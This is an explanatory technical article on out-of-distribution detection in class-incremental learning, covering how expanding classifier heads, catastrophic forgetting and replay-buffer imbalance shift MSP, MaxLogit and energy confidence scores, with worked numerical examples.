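# Out-of-distribution detection in class-incremental learning, and how growing classifier heads distort confidence scores

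## Learning classes in sequence while rejecting unknown inputs

A class-incremental learner is a classifier that learns its classes in successive groups. It might start with ten kinds of object, learn ten more when their training images arrive, and so on. At any point, it has to choose among all the classes learned so far. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the separate task of recognising an input that belongs to none of those classes, so that the system can decline to label it. An input that belongs to a learned class is in-distribution (ID).

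Learning new classes and rejecting unknown inputs interfere with each other. Most detectors derive a confidence score from the classifier's outputs and reject any input whose score falls below a threshold. New classes add outputs, and training on them alters the outputs for the old classes, so the scores keep changing. In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined four class-incremental learners with 15 detectors and found that detection gets worse as the learning steps accumulate. They name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as settings where this matters.

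### A classifier that grows by ten classes at a time

A common test case is CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images (*Large Scale Incremental Learning*, 2019). *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) divides the classes into ten tasks, each a group of ten classes learned together, and trains a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, on one task after another.

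The network has two parts. A feature extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The classifier head, which is the last layer, holds one row of weights w_c for each class c. It multiplies that row with the feature vector and adds a constant b_c:

z_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

The result z_c(x) is the logit of class c, a raw number that can be large, small or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

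p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The softmax denominator sums over every class in the head. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and therefore the largest logit.

The classifier head has ten rows after the first task and gains ten with each new task, reaching 100 after the tenth. The feature extractor stays the same size, though training continues to change its weights. Some experimenters avoid the growth by giving the head all 100 outputs from the start. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) did this in *Three types of incremental learning* and found little difference in performance from an expanding head. However, they compared performance at classifying known classes, not at rejecting unknown inputs, and a confidence score used for rejection can depend directly on the number of terms in the softmax sum.

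*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) requires a class-incremental learner to train from a stream in which different classes appear at different times, to offer a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far at any moment, and to keep its computation and memory bounded or very slow to grow. The last requirement rules out keeping every image and retraining from scratch at each step, which would otherwise avoid the difficulty.

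Their own method, iCaRL, is often used in OOD studies but departs from the softmax pattern. It trains its head with a separate sigmoid output for each class, but classifies without the head, assigning each input to the class whose stored examples have average features most similar to the input's. ElAraby and colleagues and Miao and colleagues nonetheless apply logit-based detectors to iCaRL, so the detectors may be using outputs that the method's original classification rule does not use.

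### Catastrophic forgetting and the replay buffer

Training on the second task adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that task's images, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them near the values that worked for the first. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a rapid and drastic loss of what the network had learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not, even after a small amount of training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not caused by the network being too small.

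In 2022 experiments by van de Ven and colleagues that split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, a network with no protection against forgetting ended with 7.71% accuracy over all 100 classes. A network that classified the last ten classes perfectly and got the other ninety entirely wrong would score 10%, so 7.71% is about what one would expect if the network had forgotten almost everything but the last task. The same network reached 49.78% when it trained on all the classes together. Both figures are averages over ten random seeds. In both cases, the experimenters had trained the convolutional layers on another dataset and then frozen them, which helps explain why accuracy was modest even when the network trained on all the classes together.

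The most common remedy is replay. The learner keeps a small store of old examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into the training data for each new task. With 100 stored images per class, replay raised the final accuracy in the same experiment to 37.57%. Many studies use a smaller buffer, fixed at 2,000 images in total. Rebuffi and colleagues divide that total equally among the classes seen so far, which gives 200 images per class after the first task and 20 after the tenth. While the network learns the last ten classes, it therefore sees 500 images of each new class and about 22 of each old one.

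Networks trained with replay still forget a good deal. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, over three seeds and class orders. With access to all earlier data, the network finished at 70.50% accuracy. Of the 15 methods they tested, BiC, a replay method that also corrects the imbalance between old and new outputs, had the best average accuracy across different task splits, but it finished the ten tasks at 45.20%. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to replay in general because hospitals and banks may not be free to keep old records.

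### Task-incremental and domain-incremental learning

Suppose a network learns to classify cats and dogs first, then ducks and frogs. In task-incremental learning, it receives the task identity with each test image, so for an image from the second task it only has to choose between duck and frog. In class-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task identity, so it must also distinguish cats from ducks, even though it learned them in different tasks.

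Domain-incremental learning keeps the classes fixed and changes the circumstances, as when a system learns to drive in one kind of weather and then in another. Van de Ven and colleagues ran all three versions of incremental learning on CIFAR-100, split into the same ten tasks each time. For the domain-incremental version, they reused the same ten outputs for every task, so each output stood for one class from each task.

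| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.43% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.43% | 39.00% | 37.57% |
| All data together | 78.78% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

The columns are not equally hard, since the class-incremental network chooses among 100 answers and the others among ten. Even so, replay comes within about two points of joint training in the task-incremental version, but falls short by about eight points in the domain-incremental version and about twelve in the class-incremental one.

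The distinction matters for OOD detection because domain-incremental learning adds no outputs, and task-incremental learning lets the system use only the outputs for the correct task. ElAraby and colleagues chose the class-incremental setting because each step both enlarges the head and changes which inputs count as known.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

A threshold detector gives each input a score S(x), higher for inputs that are more likely to be ID. It accepts x if S(x) is at least some threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Three scores come straight from the head:

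- Maximum softmax probability: MSP(x) = max_c p_c(x)
- MaxLogit: MaxLogit(x) = max_c z_c(x)
- Energy: E(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

The original definition of energy has a minus sign, so low values indicate known inputs. The version above reverses the sign, as ElAraby and colleagues do, so that high values indicate known inputs for all three scores.

MSP is the oldest of these scores in this field. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They found that the probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise to some digit with an average probability of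 91%. But known inputs still tended to score higher than unknown ones. For a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, a random test image scored higher than a random unknown input, either a photograph of a scene or pure noise, about 90% of the time.

MSP discards the overall size of the logits, while MaxLogit and energy keep it. For example, if a three-class head gives an input logits of 5, 2 and 1, the MSP is 0.94, the MaxLogit is 5 and the energy is 5.07. An input with logits 3, 0 and −1 has the same differences between its logits, so its MSP is also 0.94, but its MaxLogit is 3 and its energy is 3.07. The three scores are related by log MSP = MaxLogit − E, where E is the energy. Adding a constant to every logit raises MaxLogit and E by the same amount, so MSP does not change.

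*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues for keeping the absolute size of the logits, using two real images as an example. A known image and a photograph from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies, which depend on that size, were 11.19 and 7.11 with the sign used above. This is an advantage once a classifier has finished training, but while it is still learning, the size of its logits can change for reasons unrelated to whether an input is familiar.

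Feature-distance scores measure how far an input's features φ(x) lie from those of known training images, without using the classifier head. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the k closest training examples.

### Two errors, and how to count them

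A threshold detector can wrongly reject an input from a known class, or it can accept an unknown input and give it a known class's label. For example, a classifier may sort malicious files into malware families, with its operator adding classes as new families keep appearing. If the detector rejects a file from a known family, the file waits for a human analyst even though a tested removal procedure already exists. If it accepts a file from an unknown family, the security team follows the removal procedure for the wrong family, and no analyst learns that a new one is in circulation. Raising the threshold reduces these wrong labels but sends more files to the analysts.

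Two measures are standard. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of ID inputs. For the malware classifier, it is the share of unfamiliar files that would get a false family name if the operator tolerated sending 5% of familiar files to analysts.

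Suppose three known images score 9, 7 and 4, and two unknown images score 6 and 3. The known image has the higher score in five of the six possible known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. With only three known images, keeping at least 95% means keeping all of them, which puts the threshold at 4. One of the two unknown images passes, so the FPR@95 is 50%.

If the lowest score among the known images drops from 4 to 2, as might happen to an image from an old class after further training, both unknown images score higher than that image and the AUROC falls to 4/6, or 67%. The threshold must drop to 2 to accept the image, which means accepting both unknown images too, so the FPR@95 rises to 100%. A few low-scoring known inputs can therefore sharply increase FPR@95 even when most of the ranking is unchanged. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it can't show whether one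 chosen months ago still works.

### What counts as unknown

Studies in this field use the term "out-of-distribution" in two ways. In one, used by ElAraby and colleagues, it means inputs that share no class with any task in the sequence, so they remain unknown however many tasks the model learns. Miao and colleagues build such a test for CIFAR-100 from six other image collections. Some resemble CIFAR-100 in style, such as CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures of different objects. Others, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, look nothing like it.

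The alternative is to treat classes that the learner has not reached yet as unknown. In their benchmark of more than 450 combinations of learner and detector, Gupta and colleagues count every task up to the current one as ID and every later task as OOD. This is closer to the malware case, where an unfamiliar family later becomes a new class. The boundary between ID and OOD also moves with each task. After three tasks of the CIFAR-100 sequence, the detector should reject an image from the fourth task, but once the learner has trained on that task, rejecting the same image is an error.

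When the unknown inputs come from classes not yet learned, the test changes after every task. With 100 classes learned ten at a time, there are ten known and 90 unknown classes after the first task, 90 known and ten unknown after the ninth, and none left to reject after the tenth. A change in AUROC over this sequence may therefore come partly from the network and partly from the changing sets of known and unknown classes. If the unknown inputs come from unrelated image collections instead, they can stay the same throughout, which makes a decline easier to trace to the network, but this leaves out the unknown inputs that a growing classifier is most likely to receive.

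## What adding output classes does to the scores before any retraining

When a class-incremental learner starts a new task, its head gains rows, and training then changes the weights. To isolate the effect of the extra rows, suppose a classifier has learned ten classes and we add 90 rows to its head without any training. The feature extractor and the ten old rows don't change, so every image still produces the same ten old logits. But the MSP and energy scores change, because both depend on a sum over every output in the head.

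### How each score moves

Let E_old be the energy of the ten old logits, and let E_new be the energy of the new logits taken alone, log Σ exp(z_c) over the new classes. The softmax denominator was exp(E_old) before the expansion and is exp(E_old) + exp(E_new) after it. The energy of the whole head is the logarithm of that denominator:

E = log(exp(E_old) + exp(E_new)) = E_old + log(1 + exp(E_new − E_old))

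The last term is always positive, so adding outputs can only raise the energy.

Adding output classes divides the probability of every old class by the same factor, 1 + exp(E_new − E_old), so those probabilities all fall. MSP also falls if an old class still has the largest logit, but it can rise if a new class does. For example, ten logits of 0 give an MSP of 0.1, and adding an eleventh output with a logit of 5 raises it to 0.94. MaxLogit stays the same unless a new logit exceeds all the old ones.

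Adding classes raises an input's energy by log(1 + exp(E_new − E_old)), which is larger when E_old is lower. If a known image and an unknown one have the same E_new but the known image has the higher E_old, the unknown image's energy rises more and the ID-OOD gap shrinks.

### From 10 classes to 100

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a known image one logit of 4 and nine logits of 0. The softmax denominator is e⁴ + 9, or 63.6. If 90 new classes also have logits of 0, each adds e⁰ = 1, which raises the denominator to 153.6. The MSP therefore drops from 0.86 to 0.36, while the energy, which is the log of the denominator, rises from 4.15 to 5.03.

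| Score | Known image, 10 classes | Known image, 100 classes | Unknown image, 10 classes | Unknown image, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| MaxLogit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | 4.15 | 5.03 | 2.80 | 4.67 |

With ten classes, an MSP threshold of 0.6 and an energy threshold of 3.5 both accept the known image and reject the unknown one. With 100 classes, the same MSP threshold rejects both images, and the same energy threshold accepts both. In a malware classifier, the MSP error would send a file from a known family to an analyst, and the energy error would give an unknown file the name of a known family.

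The energy threshold no longer rejects any input. The 90 new logits alone have an energy of log 90, or 4.50, so no input can score below that, whatever its old logits are. The MSP threshold still accepts some inputs but is much stricter. When all other logits are 0, an image needs a top logit of 2.6 to reach an MSP of 0.6 with ten classes, and 5.0 with 100.

The known image still scores higher than the unknown one on all three scores, so the AUROC for this pair is 100% before and after. Moving the threshold fully repairs the detector. For energy, a threshold of log(exp(3.5) + 90), or 4.81, accepts and rejects the same inputs as 3.5 did before. FPR@95 wouldn't show the problem either, because its threshold is reset each time.

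The energy gap between the images shrinks from 1.36 to 0.37. The MSP gap also shrinks, from 0.41 to 0.29, but the ratio between the two MSPs grows from 1.9 to 5.1. The change in the ratio follows from the identity log MSP = MaxLogit − E. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* criticises MSP because MaxLogit and energy both tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting energy from MaxLogit cancels part of the difference between known and unknown inputs. Here the energy difference shrinks while the MaxLogit difference stays at 2, so less of the MaxLogit difference is cancelled.

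The size of the effect depends on the size of the logits. In one run that ElAraby and colleagues report, iCaRL learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. Images from the first task had a mean energy of about 18 when the network had just learned them, and unknown images scored between 6 and 8. Eight new logits of 0 would raise an energy of 18 by about one ten-millionth, and an energy of 6 by only 0.02. The increase matters when E_new comes close to the old energies, either because there are very many new outputs or because their logits are large.

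### When the ranking survives

The energy ranking survives whenever the new outputs add the same amount to the softmax denominator for every input. Call that amount M. The individual new logits may differ from one image to the next, provided that the sum of their exponentials is always M. The energy after the expansion is then a function of the old energy alone:

g(E_old) = log(exp(E_old) + M)

The derivative of g, exp(E_old) / (exp(E_old) + M), is always between 0 and 1. Because it is positive, the expansion preserves the order of the energies, including ties. AUROC depends only on how known and unknown inputs are ordered relative to each other, so it can't change. Because the derivative is below 1, the distance between any two different energies shrinks.

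ElAraby and colleagues use the same principle to argue that once AUROC has fallen, no order-preserving transformation applied equally to all scores can raise it.

MaxLogit rankings also survive as long as no new logit is the largest for any input, but MSP rankings may change even then. When an old class still has the largest logit, the new MSP is exp(MaxLogit) / (exp(E_old) + M), which depends on both the input's largest logit and its energy. Two images can therefore swap ranks even when M is the same for both.

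For example, the known image from the table, with one logit of 4 and nine of 0, has an MSP of 0.86. An unknown image with one logit of 5, one of 4 and eight of 0 has an MSP of only 0.70, because it resembles two classes at once. Adding 90 more logits of 0 lowers the known image's MSP to 0.36 and the unknown image's to 0.49, with the order flipping at the 23rd new output. Energy and MaxLogit both give the unknown image the higher score before and after the expansion, so their ranking of this pair is wrong in both cases.

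As M grows, it dominates exp(E_old) in the denominator, and MSP ranks inputs in nearly the same order as MaxLogit. This can improve the ranking. The expansion would correct a mistake rather than cause one if the image with logits of 5 and 4 were the known one.

### New outputs that respond to the input

If a row's weights are all zero, its logit is the constant b_c for every image. The rows of a working classifier have nonzero weights, so their logits differ between images. New outputs can therefore also damage the rankings that energy and MaxLogit produce.

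Suppose the unknown image in the table resembles a newly added class, so that one new output gives it a logit of 5 and the other 89 new outputs stay at 0. Although none of the old logits has changed, the unknown image now scores higher than the known one on every measure, with a MaxLogit of 5 against 4, an energy of 5.54 against 5.03, and an MSP of 0.58 against 0.36.

Adding outputs can raise the largest logit on unknown inputs even if the new outputs don't systematically resemble those inputs, because the largest of 100 otherwise similar numbers tends to be larger than the largest of ten. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed MaxLogit as a detector for classifiers with many classes, reasoning that the logits are unnormalised and therefore "not affected by the number of classes". That is true of each logit separately,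 but not of the largest one, which MaxLogit uses as its score.

Suppose each logit of an unknown image is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A known image has a logit of 3 for its own class, and its other logits are drawn the same way. With ten classes, 1.3% of unknown images have at least one logit above 3. With 100 classes, 12.6% do, and the AUROC of MaxLogit falls from 98.7% to 88.2%. Real logits aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but additional outputs do give an unknown image more chances to get a high logit.

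Extra outputs can also help, if the detector counts them as evidence against the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) describes NegLabel, a detector of this kind for models that match images with text. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes and a pool of unrelated labels, and its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names. An unknown image that closely matches one of the unrelated labels therefore scores low. A class-incremental learner can't treat its new outputs this way, because they represent classes it should accept.

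Adding classes can lower the energy score's AUROC only if the new outputs' total contribution varies with the input or training changes the old logits. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) can fall even when neither happens.

### Classifiers trained on all their classes at once

Static classifiers learn all their classes together, so they show the effect of a larger number of classes without any forgetting. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) varied the number from 50 to 1,000, drawing classes at random from ImageNet-1k, a 1,000-class photograph collection. They used 700 training images per class. The unknown images came from four other collections, one of plants, two of natural scenes, and one of textures.

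MSP's average FPR@95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. On the plant photographs alone, it rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

In a harder version, Huang and Li fixed the total at 35,000 training images, so each class had 700 images with 50 classes and only 35 with 1,000. The FPR@95 for the plants then rose by 56.74 percentage points instead of 42.34, and for one of the scene collections it rose from 14.45% to 88.02%. Part of the increase in this version therefore comes from having fewer examples of each class. A learner with a fixed replay buffer has a similar shortage of examples for its old classes.

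In their main experiments, Huang and Li used a feature extractor already trained on ImageNet-1k and trained only the last layer. A given image therefore had the same features whether the head had 50 outputs or 1,000, so changes in the features can't explain the decline. The experiments still don't isolate the arithmetic effect of adding outputs, because Huang and Li trained a new head for each number of classes, and the known test images came from more classes each time.

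An outdated threshold can't explain the decline either, since FPR@95 uses a new threshold for each classifier. A uniform addition to the denominator is an unlikely cause, because it would push the MSP ranking towards the MaxLogit ranking, which Hendrycks and colleagues found to be slightly better on ImageNet. The additional outputs more likely responded differently to different images.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this can happen to known images because a large set of classes contains many that look alike, so the classifier spreads its probability over several of them. A known image then receives a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine, even though the image is familiar. In the example with 100 classes, suppose a new class resembles the known image's own class and also gives it a logit of 4. The image's MSP falls further, from 0.36 to 0.26, which makes it look less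 familiar, while its energy rises from 5.03 to 5.33, which makes it look more familiar.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and comparing the results with those for CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 is larger than the ResNet-32 common in incremental studies.

| Training classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
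| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 90.08% | 90.22% |
| Places365, 365 classes | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 85.2% | 87.2% |

MaxLogit does better on both large datasets, but its advantage doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes. It is almost ten points with 365 classes and only two with 1,000. These averages depend strongly on the choice of unknown inputs. For the Places365 network, much of the gain comes from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rises from 72% to 98%. It rises only from 61% to 64% for photographs of other kinds of scene, which are harder to tell from the known ones.

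The energy score also does poorly with large numbers of classes. In Huang and Li's comparison at 1,000 classes, its average FPR@95 was 71.03%, against 76.96% for MSP. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* reports 33.01% for energy and 51.04% for MSP on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and unknown images, so the comparison is rough, but energy was far from reliable with 1,000 classes.

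Huang and Li's own detector, also called MOS, gives some evidence on whether the number of terms in the softmax sum is the cause. It divides the classes into groups and computes a separate softmax for each group, with an extra output, "others", for images that belong elsewhere. An image scores as known if the probability of "others" is low in at least one group. On the plant photographs, the FPR@95 of MOS rose by only 4.76 points as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000.

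At 1,000 classes, MOS had an average FPR@95 of 39.97% with eight groups based on meaning, such as animals and plants. With eight random groups of 125 classes each, the average was 68.27%, not far below the 76.96% of ordinary MSP. The large difference suggests that which classes compete with one another matters more than the number of terms in the softmax, since random groups also shorten the softmax.

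More recent work also makes it harder to attribute the decline to class count alone. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models trained in different ways. Averaged over detectors, OOD detection first improves as classification accuracy rises and then gets worse, and the result depends heavily on the combination of detector and training method. MSP is also very sensitive to whether the classifier has labelled a known image correctly. Classification usually becomes harder as classes are added, so some of the decline in MSP may reflect a larger share of misclassified known images. A k-nearest-neighbour detector was less sensitive to such mistakes, with an AUROC of 89.13% for correctly classified images and 83.96% for the rest.

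*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compares two known classes with three, in classifiers of brain signals recorded while people imagine movements. On one dataset, the energy detector worked significantly better with two classes, and no other detector showed a significant difference. On another, energy and two other detectors worked significantly better with three. A third dataset showed no significant differences. Adding one class is a very small change, so these results don't contradict the decline between 50 and 1,000 classes, but they give no reason to expect detection to get worse every time a class is added.

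### How much of the incremental decline this can explain

A class-incremental learner also ends up with a large set of classes, so some of its trouble with unknown inputs would remain even if it forgot nothing. Miao and colleagues name both the growing set of classes and catastrophic forgetting as causes of the decline. But when they tested four detectors on iCaRL as it learned CIFAR-100 in steps, all four did worse than on a model trained with the full data from every step, and the number of classes can't explain that difference.

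ElAraby and colleagues call the expanding head the structural cause of the old-new score gap, in which old tasks score lower than new ones. They support this with an artificial dataset of 16 well-separated clusters, each treated as a class. A small network learns two classes in each of eight tasks. The clusters never move, yet by the end the energy of the newest task's outputs exceeds that of the first task's outputs by about 18. However, training on each new task also changes the old logits. The experiment, run with a single seed, rules out changes in the data as the cause but doesn't separate the effect of the larger head from the effect of the training.

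In the CIFAR-10 run, the mean energy of first-task images fell from about 18 to about 6 as iCaRL learned the remaining four tasks, which put it in the range of the unknown images. Adding outputs can only raise an input's energy, so training must have lowered the old logits.

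## Why training on new classes lowers the scores of old ones

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, and its derivative shows how training on an image of a new class lowers the logits of old classes.

### One training step

For an image x of class y, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

L = −log p_y(x) = −z_y(x) + log Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

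Its derivative with respect to the logit of class c is:

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 if c is the correct class, and p_c if it isn't

Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its derivative. The correct class has a negative derivative, so its logit rises. The logits of all the other classes fall, each in proportion to the probability that class currently receives. Training therefore pushes an old class's logit up only when the network trains on an image of that class.

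Suppose a network has learned ten classes, including buses, and now has to learn ten more, including lorries. A photograph of a lorry gets a logit of 3 for "bus" and 0 for the other 19 classes, which gives probabilities of 0.51 for "bus" and 0.026 for each of the others. If we could adjust the logits directly, one step of size 1 would raise the lorry logit from 0 to 0.97, lower the bus logit from 3 to 2.49, and lower the remaining 18 by 0.026 each, so the changes sum to zero.

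In practice, training adjusts the weights, and each row of weights serves every image. A step on image x changes the row for class c by −η (∂L/∂z_c) φ(x), where η is the learning rate. If the feature extractor stays fixed, the class's logit for another image x′ then changes by:

Δz_c(x′) = −η (∂L/∂z_c) φ(x) · φ(x′)

The constant b_c also changes, which shifts the logit by the same amount for every image. In a standard ResNet, the features are averages of non-negative numbers, so φ(x) · φ(x′) can't be negative. A step that lowers the bus logit on a lorry therefore also lowers it on photographs of buses, most of all on those that share the most features with the lorry. The step also changes the feature extractor, which can raise or lower the logits of old images.

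The downward push on an old class's logit weakens as that class's probability shrinks. If one old and one new logit start out equal and the model trains only on images of the new class, again with a step size of 1, the new logit leads by 3.0 after ten steps, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. Without old examples the lead keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3.

### How a small replay buffer tips the balance

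Replaying images of an old class raises its score, which can offset the decrease from training on other classes. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to the constant b_c is zero, so the average of p_c over the training images equals class c's share of those images. The network's scores therefore reflect how common each class is in the training data as well as what the class looks like.

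With the 2,000-image buffer that Miao and colleagues use on CIFAR-100, old classes become rarer in that mixture at every step, while each new class always has 500 training images.

| Task being learned | Old classes | Stored images per old class | New-to-old ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 10 | 200 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 3rd | 20 | 100 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 5th | 40 | 50 | 10 | 2.3 |
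| 10th | 90 | 22 | 22.5 | 3.1 |

The logarithm matters because it translates directly into logits. By Bayes' rule, a network that fits its training mixture perfectly has logits of the form:

z_c(x) = log P(x | c) + log π_c + k(x)

Here P(x | c) is the likelihood of the image under class c, π_c is the class's share of the training data, and k(x) is any quantity that does not depend on the class. If the test set has equally many images per class, the training shares should also be equal. Compared with equal shares, the tenth task gives every new class an advantage of 3.1 over every old one. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and test frequencies a prior shift.

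An advantage of 3.1 divides the odds for an old class by 22.5. If a network with balanced training would give an old image a probability of 99% for its own class and 1% for a new one, the imbalance reduces the 99% to 81%. If the balanced network would have given 90%, the imbalance reduces it to 29%, and the classifier assigns the image to the new class.

The prior shift lowers the MSP of some old images but raises the MSP of an unknown image that fits all 100 classes equally badly. A balanced network gives each class 1% for such an image. After the tenth task, each new class gets 7.1% and each old class 0.3%, so the image's MSP rises from 1% to 7.1%. The ten new classes together receive 71% of the probability.

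The figure of 3.1 is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Filling half of every training batch from the buffer reduces the ratio to nine and its logarithm to 2.2. A network may also memorise its training images and give each of them a probability near 1. Its average probabilities then match the class shares automatically, so we can infer little from them about new images.

### Why replay doesn't fix the level of the logits

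The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same number k is added to every logit, even if k differs from one image to the next. MaxLogit and energy both change by k, so they depend on the overall level of the logits, which the loss doesn't determine. That level depends on the initial weights, the path training takes, and any separate penalty for large weights.

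Suppose a stored image has a logit of 18 for its own class and 0 for nine others. If later training lowers all ten logits by 12, to 6 and −12, the loss on the image stays the same, so replaying it does not restore the old values. The network still classifies the image correctly, and its MSP is unchanged. But its energy has fallen from 18 to 6, so an unknown image with an energy of 7, which used to score far below it, now scores above it.

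ElAraby and colleagues give this as the reason replay can protect accuracy without protecting detection. It explains why nothing stops the old scores from falling, but not why they fall or why they would fall further for known images than for unknown ones.

The size of the original logits may be part of the reason. If training shrinks an old class's weights to a third of their size, a known image's logit of 18 drops by 12 to 6, while an unknown image's logit of 6 drops by only 4 to 2. The new outputs may then offset the unknown image's smaller drop, keeping its total energy about the same.

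### Losses built on sigmoids

Some learners give each class its own yes-or-no output, σ(z_c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)), and train each one separately. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_c is σ(z_c) − 1 for the correct class and σ(z_c) for every other class. It resembles the softmax derivative but depends only on the class's own logit. Unlike with softmax, adding a constant to all logits changes the loss, because a logit of 0 always means a probability of 0.5.

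Class imbalance therefore affects the value of an old logit itself, not just its position relative to the new ones. In the first CIFAR-100 task, a class makes up 500 of 5,000 training images, so its log-odds are −2.2. By the tenth task, it makes up about 22 of 7,000, and its log-odds are −5.7. If the network learns these frequencies, they alone lower the class's logit by about 3.6.

A sigmoid loss still barely penalizes a drop in a high logit. If the correct class's logit falls from 18 to 6, the loss rises from practically zero to only 0.0025.

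The distinction matters for iCaRL because Rebuffi and colleagues' published method uses sigmoids. For the old classes, it also replaces the yes-or-no labels with the network's outputs from before the new task. When the network trains on a lorry, the loss therefore pulls the bus output towards its previous value, not towards zero, and the softmax derivation doesn't describe the method exactly. But if the bus logit was 18, its previous output was almost exactly 1, and a logit of 6 gives a loss of only 0.0025 against that target. The published iCaRL loss would therefore do little to prevent a fall from 18 to 6.

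### Measured changes in the scores

ElAraby and colleagues followed the first CIFAR-10 task through the whole iCaRL run. The task's mean energy fell from 18 to 6 and the AUROC of the energy score on it dropped by 35 percentage points, but classification accuracy on the task stayed high. With every task, the energies of known images shifted down while those of unknown images hardly moved, until the two overlapped almost entirely. Known energies also fell into the unknown range in all four continual-learning methods they plotted. They don't state how many random seeds the plots are based on.

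Class imbalance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Energy exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, so the mean largest logit must have been between 17.3 and 18 with two classes and between 3.7 and 6 with ten, a fall of at least 11. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Even if only 200 old images were stored, or 25 for each of the eight old classes, the log ratio of new to old images per class would be 5.3. The imbalance would then account for less than half of the fall, and the rest would have to come from the free level of the logits or from changes in the features.

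Miao and colleagues measured the classifier's confidence instead of its energy. They trained iCaRL on CIFAR-100 and plotted the mean confidence for test images from each group of classes and for six collections of unknown images. Images from old classes received lower confidence than those from new classes, and often lower than the unknown images. Unknown images assigned to new classes received much higher confidence than those assigned to old classes. The difference between old and new classes grew with the number of steps. Miao and colleagues draw the same conclusion for class-incremental learners in general, with plots for three other methods, and average their results over three runs.

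Averaging over all known classes partly hides this failure. In the same benchmark, MSP separates known from unknown images with an AUROC of 67.8% for iCaRL, averaged over the ten steps and six unknown collections. Many old images score below the unknown ones, but the result is still well above chance because the average includes the newest classes, where confidence is high.

A network with a frozen feature extractor shows a similar difference between old and new tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) split ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, into five tasks and trained a classifier on them one after another. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and trained only the classifier and a small set of prompts, which are extra inputs that adapt the network to each task. They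 stored no old images.

They then treated each learned task as the known data and the next task's classes as unknown. The false positive rate was considerably higher for the older tasks. Their classifier passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions, so an update affects mainly images with similar feature values. In the gradient formula, this makes φ(x) · φ(x′) small when two images differ, which should protect old classes. The design reduced forgetting in classification, but the detector still worked better on recent tasks.

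This result suggests that the problem can occur without large changes in the feature extractor, although the prompts can still alter the features somewhat. It is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 run that scores fall over time, because Udayangani and colleagues compare different tasks at a single moment. The older tasks may contain classes that are harder to tell from the unknown ones. ElAraby and colleagues rule out that explanation by following the same task from one step to the next.

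### Falling known scores and rising unknown ones

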